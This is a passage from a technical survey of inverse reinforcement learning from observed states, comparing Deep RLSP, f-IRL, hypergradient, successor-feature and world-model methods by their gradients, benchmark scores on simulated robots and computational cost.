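The two gradients are equal if Alice always starts in the same state, the world is deterministic, and the robot considers itself equally likely to have looked at each of the $T$ steps. With several possible starting states, the formula $e^{R(\tau)}/Z$ would wrongly give more probability to those from which Alice can get more reward. The observation time matters because RLSP assumes that the robot looks at the end. For the vase with $T = 2$ and $\theta = 0$, RLSP's gradient is −1.25. If the robot is equally likely to have looked after the first step or at the end, the gradient is 1/3 − 5/4, or about −0.92,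 because an intact vase is weaker evidence when Alice may have had only one chance to break it.

The trajectories in this version also continue past the observed state. In the earlier example of flour and eggs on the counter, some of them go on to include baking a cake, so this gradient, unlike RLSP's, can raise the reward for cake.

### When the policy never gets there

f-IRL finds trajectories through the observed states by running the policy forwards and giving more weight to runs that visit those states. This is close to rejection sampling, and it can likewise fail when such runs are rare. Suppose Alice reaches the observed states only by making the right one of two choices ten times in a row, and the policy still chooses at random. There is an 82% chance that no run in a batch of 200 reaches them. With exact ratios, $u$ is then zero for every sampled state, so the covariance is zero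 and the reward doesn't change. Deep RLSP avoids this by starting at the observed states but, unlike f-IRL, it needs inverse models.

The reverse divergence can reduce the problem because it uses the logarithm of the ratio. Ratios of one in a thousand and one in a million are both practically zero, but their logarithms differ by 6.9. This helps only if the classifier still sensibly ranks states that look nothing like the observations.

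Ni and colleagues found that f-IRL learned slowly when the policy was far from the expert, so in the robot experiments they biased the gradient by computing the covariance over a mixture of ten trajectories from the policy and ten from the expert. The expert's trajectories visit the observed states by definition, so the mixture always includes states the learner can learn from. However, the learner now needs whole sequences of states instead of individual states.

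In the example of A and B, the mixture contains A 65% of the time at $\theta = 0$, and the biased gradient is −0.27 instead of −0.30. If the policy chose A only 1% of the time, the true gradient would be −0.79 and the biased one about −19. The biased gradient has the right sign in both cases, and the Adam optimizer that Ni and colleagues used makes the steps less sensitive to the gradient's size. With many parameters, the gradient's direction can be wrong as well as its size. The bias disappears when the policy matches the expert, because every ratio is then 1. If an exact match is impossible, training may stop at a different reward.

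### Results on simulated robots

Ni and colleagues tested f-IRL on four MuJoCo robots. The table shows each method's score with one expert trajectory, as a fraction of the expert's score and averaged over three seeds. The f-IRL column uses the forward divergence. The second column is maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the reward-gradient difference. f-MAX is an adversarial method that learns only a policy.

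| Robot | f-IRL | Reward-gradient difference | f-MAX | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Walker | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Cheetah | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Ant | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

On three of the robots, f-IRL and the simpler gradient scored within 0.02 of each other. The difference on the ant may come from a single failed run, since the simpler method's scores there had a mean of 3,179 and a standard deviation of 2,721. With 16 trajectories the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.84 and 0.81. The adversarial methods did worse almost everywhere, but Ni and colleagues found both very sensitive to their settings. They could not get AIRL to work well despite a lot of tuning, so AIRL's scores may reflect the difficulty of tuning it more than the best it can do.

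The learned rewards worked better than those for pouring almonds or balancing on one leg. Ni and colleagues used them to train new policies from scratch. With the f-IRL rewards, the new policies' scores, averaged over the three divergences, were 0.93 of the expert's on the hopper, 0.88 on the walker, 1.02 on the cheetah and 0.82 on the ant. With the reward-gradient difference, the scores were 0.93, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.79, in the same order.

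Deep RLSP reached about 0.46 on the forward cheetah from 50 states. An expert trajectory for the cheetah has about 1,000 states, so the two results don't show which estimator is better. Nobody seems to have given both methods the same observations.

Ni and colleagues also tested whether a learned reward still works in a different body, which matters for a household robot that learns from a human. They learned a reward from a healthy four-legged ant running forward, then used it to train an ant with two shrunken, disabled legs. The second ant needs a different gait, so copying the first ant's movements doesn't help.

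| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| GAIL's policy from the healthy ant | −29.9 |
| AIRL's reward | 130.3 |
| f-IRL's reward | 141.1 |
| Reward from the reward-gradient difference | 145.5 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

The copied policy failed and the learned rewards were useful, but f-IRL's reward gave only 45% of the score that the true reward did, slightly less than the simpler method. Ni and colleagues also report a score of 232.5, but this is from the best seed with up to 50 expert trajectories, so it isn't comparable with the other figures. They took the GAIL and AIRL scores from the AIRL paper because they could not reproduce AIRL's result.

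In theory, the reward could transfer perfectly. If the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment meets a mild condition on how its states connect, a state-only reward that reproduces the expert's optimal policy equals the true reward up to a constant. The ant's score shows that a reward can work well in the original body and still fall far short of this ideal.

### Chance in the transitions

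The f-IRL derivation assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* notes that this form holds only in deterministic environments. Ni and colleagues account for random transitions by multiplying this exponential by the transition probabilities, but a Boltzmann-rational person's trajectories still don't follow the resulting distribution.

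Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an example in which Alice chooses between a safe road and a risky shortcut. The safe road always gives a reward of 1, while the shortcut gives 1 half the time and −100 otherwise. Without discounting, the trajectories have weights of $e$ for the safe road, $e/2$ for a lucky shortcut and almost zero for an unlucky one. The formula implies that Alice takes the shortcut a third of the time and is almost always lucky when she does. No real policy could achieve this, because anyone who takes the shortcut is unlucky half the time. A Boltzmann-rational Alice would expect −49.5 from the shortcut and almost never take it.

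In a random world, an f-IRL gradient can therefore attribute chance outcomes to Alice, as the backward-minus-forward estimator does in the example of sun and rain. Many independent observations help both estimators. At the true reward, the policy's state distribution matches the observations, so all the ratios are 1 and the gradient is zero.

To make the gradient exact away from that point too, one has to differentiate only Alice's choice of actions, which is the part of a trajectory she controls. This replaces the summed reward gradients with $\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. For a policy that is Boltzmann-rational for a reward, that sum includes the transition correction, which would take as much computation to estimate here as it does for Deep RLSP.

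### State-distribution matching in 2026

Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026), in *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a gradient of this kind for a policy that has its own parameters and no reward behind it:

$$\nabla_\theta D = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_{t' \ge t} h\big(u(s_{t'})\big)\Big],$$

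where $h(u)$ is $-u$ for the forward divergence and $1 - \ln u$ for the reverse one. It remains valid when the transitions are random. A classifier again supplies the ratios.

They apply it to image generators that turn noise into a picture in many small steps. The generator stays fixed, and the policy chooses settings along the way, such as how much fresh noise to add. The observed states are real pictures with various amounts of noise, not arranged into trajectories. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, training the policy took about one eighteenth of the computation of a fine search over three settings, though a coarse search over two settings would have taken slightly less. The pictures were about as good as those from hand-tuned settings, a little better in some tests and worse in others. The method learns no reward, so there is none to reuse with another generator or another body.

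Other work replaces the density ratio with optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. Suppose all the observed states are at position 10 on a line. A policy that stays at position 0 and one that stays at position 5 both have a ratio of zero everywhere they go, although the second is closer. Their optimal transport distances are 10 and 5, so optimal transport can guide a policy that has never visited an observed state. *FOCUS* (2026) uses it to compare short simulated movements with segments of state-only demonstrations, and trains the policy by differentiating through the simulator. Ni and colleagues had already derived a reward gradient for this family of distances. The gradient is the same covariance, with the output of a trained critic network in place of the ratio, but their robot experiments used only ratio-based divergences.

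Transport needs a sensible distance between states, and that distance depends on the features used. *FOCUS* describes an earlier method, LWAIL, that measures distances in a representation learned from random, unlabeled states. Deep RLSP's autoencoder learns its features from the same kind of data and misses things that never happen at random, so LWAIL probably misses them too.

A state distribution also omits the order in which states occur. People who walk clockwise and counterclockwise around a table visit the same positions equally often, so f-IRL can't distinguish them if the state contains no velocity. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) matches pairs of consecutive states instead, which distinguishes the two directions but requires two observations in quick succession rather than one. The method's reward scores each transition by how well it fits the expert's transitions,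 and the program has to estimate this reward again whenever the policy improves.

*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* avoids repeated estimation when it improves a generative model. It trains a classifier once to distinguish real data from the original model's output, and uses the logarithm of the estimated ratio of their probabilities as a fixed reward. A penalty keeps the new model close to the original. In the example of A and B, if the original policy chooses each half the time, the rewards are $\ln 1.6$ for A and $\ln 0.4$ for B. They differ by $\ln 4$, the answer that f-IRL reaches by gradient descent. Training the classifier once is enough because this reward concerns only the finished product. Alice cares about many of the states along the way, and classifying only her final state can't separate their rewards.

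## What the computation costs and how to reduce it

To judge intermediate states, a learner has to update its policy as its reward estimate changes. For a simulated robot, this policy training takes up most of a Deep RLSP run.

### A budget for one run

Lindner and colleagues make at most ten reward updates at each horizon from one step to ten, so a run has at most 100 updates. On the cheetah, the policy trains for 10,000 steps per update. Each update also uses 200 simulated pasts and 200 forward runs, for a total of at most 200 × 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110,000 steps in each direction over the whole run.

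| Part of a cheetah run | Steps, at most |
|---|---|
| Random rollouts to train the features | 100,000 |
| Random rollouts to train the inverse dynamics | 1,000,000 |
| Policy training between reward updates | 1,000,000 |
| Simulated pasts | 110,000 |
| Forward runs from the start of those pasts | 110,000 |
| Training a new policy on the final reward | 2,000,000 |

The first two rows assume that a rollout lasts 1,000 steps, the standard length of a cheetah episode. The table leaves out the inverse policy because the published settings give its batch size, 500 simulated transitions, but not the number of batches.

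Policy training accounts for 3 million of the 4.3 million steps, and simulating the past for 110,000. The difference in compute is even larger than the difference in steps, because a step of policy training usually updates several networks, while a step into the past only runs two networks once. Training the inverse dynamics network also takes a lot of compute, with about 200,000 updates of a large network over 100 passes through its million examples. But this happens only once, and different tasks with the same robot can share the trained network.

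Restoring the transition correction would add at most 200 × 10 × (1² + 2² + … + 10²) = 770,000 simulator steps over the whole run, which is less than the policy training between updates.

Lindner and colleagues train a policy on the final reward for 2 million steps, 200 times as many as the policy gets between two reward updates during inference. Training that long for every update would take 200 million steps, more than they could run. They reduce the problem by continuing from the previous policy instead of starting again, but the policy still lags behind the reward. In preliminary experiments on jumping and balancing, the policy learned during inference did better than the one trained afterwards on the final reward, and longer training between updates narrowed this gap. They lacked the computing resources to evaluate the version with longer training.

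The pendulum is an exception because each update trains a new policy from scratch for 50,000 steps, nearly as many as the 60,000 used for the final policy. Unfinished training is therefore unlikely to explain the failed pendulum runs, and training the policy longer at each update would probably not have fixed them.

### One policy step per reward step

A learner can save time by updating the reward without waiting for the policy to finish training. The algorithm in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* alternates between one policy improvement step and one gradient step on the reward. Because the policy is never quite optimal for the current reward, the gradient is biased, but the paper proves that this bias can be kept small.

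The proof follows the error in the action values. Let $e_k$ be the largest difference, after update $k$, between the values under the current policy and the values under the best policy for the current reward. Then

$$e_k \le \gamma\, e_{k-1} + 2L\,\lVert \theta_k - \theta_{k-1} \rVert,$$

where $L$ bounds how fast the values change with the reward weights. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes rewards count for less the later they come. Each policy improvement shrinks the old error by the factor $\gamma$, and each change in the reward adds new error. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and every reward step adds 0.1, the error settles at no more than 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. With reward steps a tenth as large, it settles at 0.1. The policy therefore has to move on a fast time scale and the reward on a slow one.

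For a run of $K$ updates, the paper sets the reward's step size in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. The average policy error and the average squared gradient then both fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving them takes four times as many updates. A small gradient only shows that the reward is near a stationary point. With full demonstrations and a linear reward, the likelihood is concave, so any stationary point is the best solution. The likelihood of a single observed state can have several peaks, as in the example of the carpet and tile walks, so a stationary point would not be guaranteed to be the best solution there.

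The theorem assumes that the learner can evaluate each policy exactly, but in the experiments the policy trained for ten episodes between reward updates, continuing from its previous weights. For the cheetah, ten episodes are 10,000 steps, as many as Deep RLSP uses. Deep RLSP was therefore already close to a single-loop method, and adopting the 2022 algorithm would save little computation.

The theory suggests that Deep RLSP could use the same amount of computation differently, making 1,000 small reward updates with 1,000 policy steps each instead of 100 larger ones with 10,000. It would simulate 20 pasts per update instead of 200 to keep the total amount of simulation the same. The individual gradients would be noisier, but the policy would have less to adjust to after each update. This is an inference that the theorem doesn't cover, because the theorem assumes a fixed set of demonstrations.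 In Deep RLSP, the simulated pasts change with the reward and come from an inverse policy that also lags behind.

The saving doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. With a state-only reward and the states of one expert trajectory, the single-loop method reached 0.86 of the expert's score on the hopper, 0.88 on the cheetah, 0.82 on the walker, 0.79 on the ant and 1.01 on a simulated humanoid. f-IRL scored within 3% of it on every robot. f-IRL also updates its reward before the policy has finished training, but it has no such convergence proof. An ant with two disabled legs scored 188 when trained with the reward the single-loop method had learned, compared with 156 for f-IRL's learned reward and 320 for the true reward.

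The method needs an average over the expert's trajectories. If the reward depends only on the state, many unconnected snapshots could probably replace the trajectories, as with f-IRL. The gradient discounts later states, so the learner would also have to know when each snapshot was taken or leave out the discounting. A single snapshot would not be enough, for the same reason that it can't train a reward network.

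### Differentiating through the policy

Instead of keeping the policy's lag small, a learner can calculate how the fully trained policy would respond to a change in the reward. The result is called a hypergradient. Let $w$ be the parameters of the policy network, $\ell(w, \theta)$ the loss that policy training minimizes for reward weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}(w)$ a measure of how badly the policy fits the data. If $w$ has reached the minimum of $\ell$, then

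$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\big(\nabla^2_{\theta w}\, \ell\big)\,\big(\nabla^2_{w}\, \ell\big)^{-1}\, \nabla_w \mathcal{L}.$$

The first factor describes how a change in the reward weights changes the loss's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The middle factor, the inverse of the loss's curvature, converts that change into a shift in the loss's minimum. The last factor is the change in the policy that would fit the data better.

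In the earlier example, Alice is at A in 80% of observations and at B in the rest. Suppose the policy chooses A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ and A has reward $\theta$, so policy training ends at $w = \theta$. At $\theta = 0$, the last factor is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, the curvature is $p(1-p) = 0.25$ and the mixed derivative is −0.25. The hypergradient is therefore −(−0.25)(1/0.25)(−0.3) = −0.3. Gradient descent with this value raises $\theta$ at the same rate as the ordinary reward-gradient difference.

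The ordinary difference and the hypergradient agree when the policy is fully trained and the network can represent it exactly, because the difference is then already the derivative of the likelihood through the policy. The hypergradient computes the same derivative in more steps, so it is unlikely to do much better on a large set of demonstrations.

The longer route takes a lot of computation because it uses the curvature, a matrix with 100 million entries for a policy with 10,000 parameters. In *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026) replace it with the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives. They prove that the two matrices are proportional if the policy is fully trained and its network can represent the Boltzmann-rational policy. In the example, the Fisher information is also $p(1-p)$. If training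 stops early, at $w = 1$ for a reward of $\theta = 2$, the true curvature is 0.29 and the Fisher information is 0.20. The approximation therefore depends on nearly complete policy training, which the single-loop method avoids.

The Fisher matrix can also be compressed into a sketch that keeps only a few dozen of its most important directions. In one test, updates with 64 directions were 1.17 times as fast as with the full matrix and fitted the demonstrations better. In another comparison, the sketch reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 1.31.

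Sevriukov and colleagues then gave their methods and the single-loop method 24 hours each on two small control tasks. All of them learned to balance a pole perfectly. On the other task, where the expert scored −23.2, new policies trained on the learned rewards scored −25.4 for the single-loop method, −28.6 for the sketched method and −36.8 for the full-matrix method. The hypergradient rewards ranked trajectories more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.95 with the true reward, against 0.91 for the single-loop reward. The sketched method matched the single-loop method's performance with about a tenth as many reward updates, but each update took longer, so it did not clearly save time.

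Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, avoid the curvature altogether. They use the fact that a fully trained policy is Boltzmann-rational, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{W(s,a) - U(s)}{\tau}.$$

Here $U(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of reward gradients from state $s$, and $W(s,a)$ is the same sum once the person has chosen action $a$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the policy is. Networks can learn $U$ and $W$ the same way they learn to predict future reward, with the reward gradient in place of the reward.

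The number of samples the method needs grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the target for the average squared gradient. The best earlier method for continuous worlds needed $1/\epsilon^3$. Halving the target therefore takes about four times as many samples instead of eight. Some error remains no matter how many samples are used, because a real network can't represent every Boltzmann-rational policy. The method still has an inner loop, but its number of policy updates grows only with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$.

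Saxena and colleagues tested the method on a walking robot and a running cheetah, using 500 preference labels from a scripted teacher. Across five random seeds, the method earned more reward than the earlier one on both tasks. Each policy network had about 2.6 million parameters, so its curvature matrix would have had 7 trillion entries.

Neither method was designed for observed states. Sevriukov and colleagues' method requires a record of the expert's actions, and Saxena and colleagues' method requires someone to compare clips of the robot's own behavior. But a simulated past contains actions, so $U$ and $W$ could be used in a way that nobody seems to have tried. With a linear reward and a temperature of 1, $W(s,a) - U(s)$ is, apart from discounting, the one-step gradient $g_t$ from the exact RLSP derivation. Summing this difference over the steps of each simulated past, instead of subtracting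 forward feature counts from backward ones, would restore the transition correction without extra simulator runs.

This would remove the false preference for sun and the reversed one in the vase and cat example. Because $U$ and $W$ extend beyond the moment of observation, it could also infer that Alice wanted the cake she had not yet baked. Deep RLSP has only 30 reward weights, so each network would need 30 outputs. But the learner would have to update both networks as the policy changes, and errors in the inverse models would still lead to implausible pasts.

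### Matching features without a lasting reward

If the robot only has to copy a behavior, it may not need a reward function that lasts. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, train a network to predict the discounted feature counts that follow each state and action, known as successor features. They then use the difference between the expert's counts and the policy's counts directly as reward weights:

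$$\theta \propto \hat F_{\text{expert}} - \hat F_{\pi}.$$

The same network also gives the value of every action under these weights, so the policy needs no separate value network. Learning becomes a single reinforcement learning problem in which the weights change automatically with the policy.

Deep RLSP also computes a difference in feature counts, but it adds a small fraction of each difference to the existing weights. In the example of A and B, the ordinary gradient increases the weight until it reaches $\ln 4$. Successor feature matching starts with a positive weight on A, reduces it as the policy approaches 80%, and would make it negative if the policy reached 90%. At a perfect match the weight is zero, so the method has learned what Alice does but provides no reward for training a robot with a different body.

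Jain and colleagues tested their method on ten simulated tasks, using the states but not the actions from one expert demonstration. It scored 16% higher on average than the competing methods. Each run took a million steps and about two and a half hours on one A100 graphics processor. With a weaker policy-training algorithm, the method performed about as well, while the adversarial methods got worse.

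They also compared ways of learning the features. Training them to help predict the next state worked best. Autoencoder features, which Deep RLSP uses, also did well. Random features were good enough for a four-legged robot but not for the cheetah or the walker. This is evidence that Deep RLSP could gain from features trained on the dynamics, but it is weak because learning from a single observed state puts different demands on the features.

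The method needs one complete trajectory because the expert's counts give less weight to later states. If only $s_0$ is available, the calculation could treat the expert as having stayed in that state throughout. This might work for a running cheetah, whose speed hardly changes, but when the task is to reach a particular state, it would ignore how the expert got there. Simulated pasts could also replace the missing trajectory, but the inverse policy that produces them depends on the current policy, so the target would change during training. Both suggestions are inferences.

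### Training each part once

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, completely remove the alternation between reward and policy. They start from a diffusion policy, which produces actions by repeatedly nudging random noise towards what an expert would do. The nudges approximate the slope of $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ with respect to the action. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, $\ln \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and $V$ doesn't depend on the action, so the slope of $\ln \pi$ is also the slope of $Q$. The method can therefore estimate, from a record of the expert's actions, how the value changes between similar actions, without any policy training.

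The algorithm has three stages:

1. It trains a network for $Q$ whose slopes match those of the diffusion policy, and then a network for $V$.
2. It adds an offset $b(s)$ to both, because the slopes show nothing about differences in value between states.
3. It calculates the reward as $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state, and trains a reward network on the results.

The second stage chooses the offset $b$ more than it infers it, because changing $b$ changes the reward by $b(s) - \gamma b(s')$, a form of potential-based shaping that no record of behavior can rule out. Chen and colleagues choose the offset that keeps the implied rewards small and makes the value zero in states where the task has ended. This convention seems sensible. Across six settings, the recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.69 for the single-loop method,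 and removing the offset made the results worse.

Training, including that of the diffusion policy, took 0.4 to 1.9 hours per task, compared with 1.4 to 3.8 hours for the fastest competitor on each task and 9.5 to 18.5 hours for the single-loop method. This comparison slightly overstates the time saving because the output is only a reward. A robot would still have to train a policy on that reward once, while the single-loop method already produces a policy.

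In exchange, the method needs recorded actions, so it can't be used on a single observed state or several unconnected ones, which contain none. It also needs enough actions to show how the expert's choices vary. Performance fell when Chen and colleagues used half or a quarter of the demonstrations.

Simulated pasts do contain actions, but training on them once would not be enough, because they depend on the reward estimate used to simulate them. Suppose the robot finds a vase broken after two steps. Pasts simulated with $\theta = 0$ contain 1.67 broken states on average, and fitting a reward to them gives a weight of 0.77. Pasts simulated with that weight contain 1.81, and fitting again gives 1.26. Alternating between simulating and fitting in this way is the expectation–maximization algorithm. Another inference is that loop-free recovery might reduce the computation per round, but that with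 unobserved pasts the learner would still need several rounds, each with a new policy and inverse policy.

### Trial and error in a learned model

Time on a physical robot is usually scarcer than computing. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) move much of the trial and error into a world model, a network that predicts what each action will lead to. The robot receives recordings of a task that contain no actions or rewards. An encoder compresses its camera images into a short list of numbers, and the world model predicts how those numbers will change. A reward network learns to score pairs of consecutive observations from the recordings higher than pairs from the robot's own experience.

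Before each movement, the robot tries out many plans in the model, scores them with the current reward and value estimates, and acts on the best ones. It then adds the real outcome to its data, and all the networks continue training.

Han and colleagues' system trained a robot arm to pick up and place an object with a success rate of 82% in under 40 minutes, including resets and network updates. Behavior cloning, which copies recorded actions, reached 12%, and a reinforcement learning method that received both rewards and recorded actions reached 0%. Without planning, the system's success rate was 16%, and without planning and the world model it was 0%. These figures are for the best saved version from each of three runs. The full system's rate at the end of training was 68%, so an engineer would need to know when to stop to get the more reliable robot. The system reduces robot time but not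 computation, because it has to evaluate many imagined plans for every movement.

Han and colleagues' success with a learned model is relevant to Deep RLSP's failure with one. Lindner and colleagues trained Deep RLSP's learned forward model only on the initial rollouts, whereas Han and colleagues' model keeps learning from what the robot does. If a plan exploits an error in the model, carrying out the plan produces the data to correct that error. A learned model can also start from any state, as Deep RLSP's forward runs require, whereas nobody can reset a real room to the beginning of a simulated past.

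The system cannot currently learn from unconnected states because its reward network needs pairs of consecutive observations. A reward for single observations would remove that requirement, but learning it would still require many observations to avoid the degenerate reward. Using the world model for Deep RLSP would also require an inverse model that runs backwards through the compressed states, which the system lacks. The inverse model would have to keep changing as the encoder changes during training, and a changing inverse model did not help Deep RLSP.

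| Method | Input | What it simulates | Inner loop | Main approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep RLSP | One or a few states, and a simulator | Pasts, then the policy from their first states | 10,000 policy steps per update on the cheetah | Learned inverse models, no transition correction |
| Single-loop maximum likelihood | Expert trajectories, with or without actions | The current policy | One policy step per update in theory, ten episodes in practice | The policy lags behind the reward |
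| Fisher hypergradient | Expert states and actions | The current policy | Nearly complete policy training | A sketched Fisher matrix replaces the curvature |
| Boltzmann hypergradient | Preferences between clips | The current policy | Several policy steps per update | The policy network is close to Boltzmann-rational |
| Successor feature matching | One trajectory of states | The current policy | None | Matching learned features is enough, and no reward remains |
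| Loop-free recovery | Expert states and actions, and stored rollouts of a reference policy | Nothing during training | None | Slopes from a diffusion policy, offset set by convention |
| Online world model | Sequences of observations | Plans in a learned model | No separate loop, all networks train together | Learned dynamics, reward and values |
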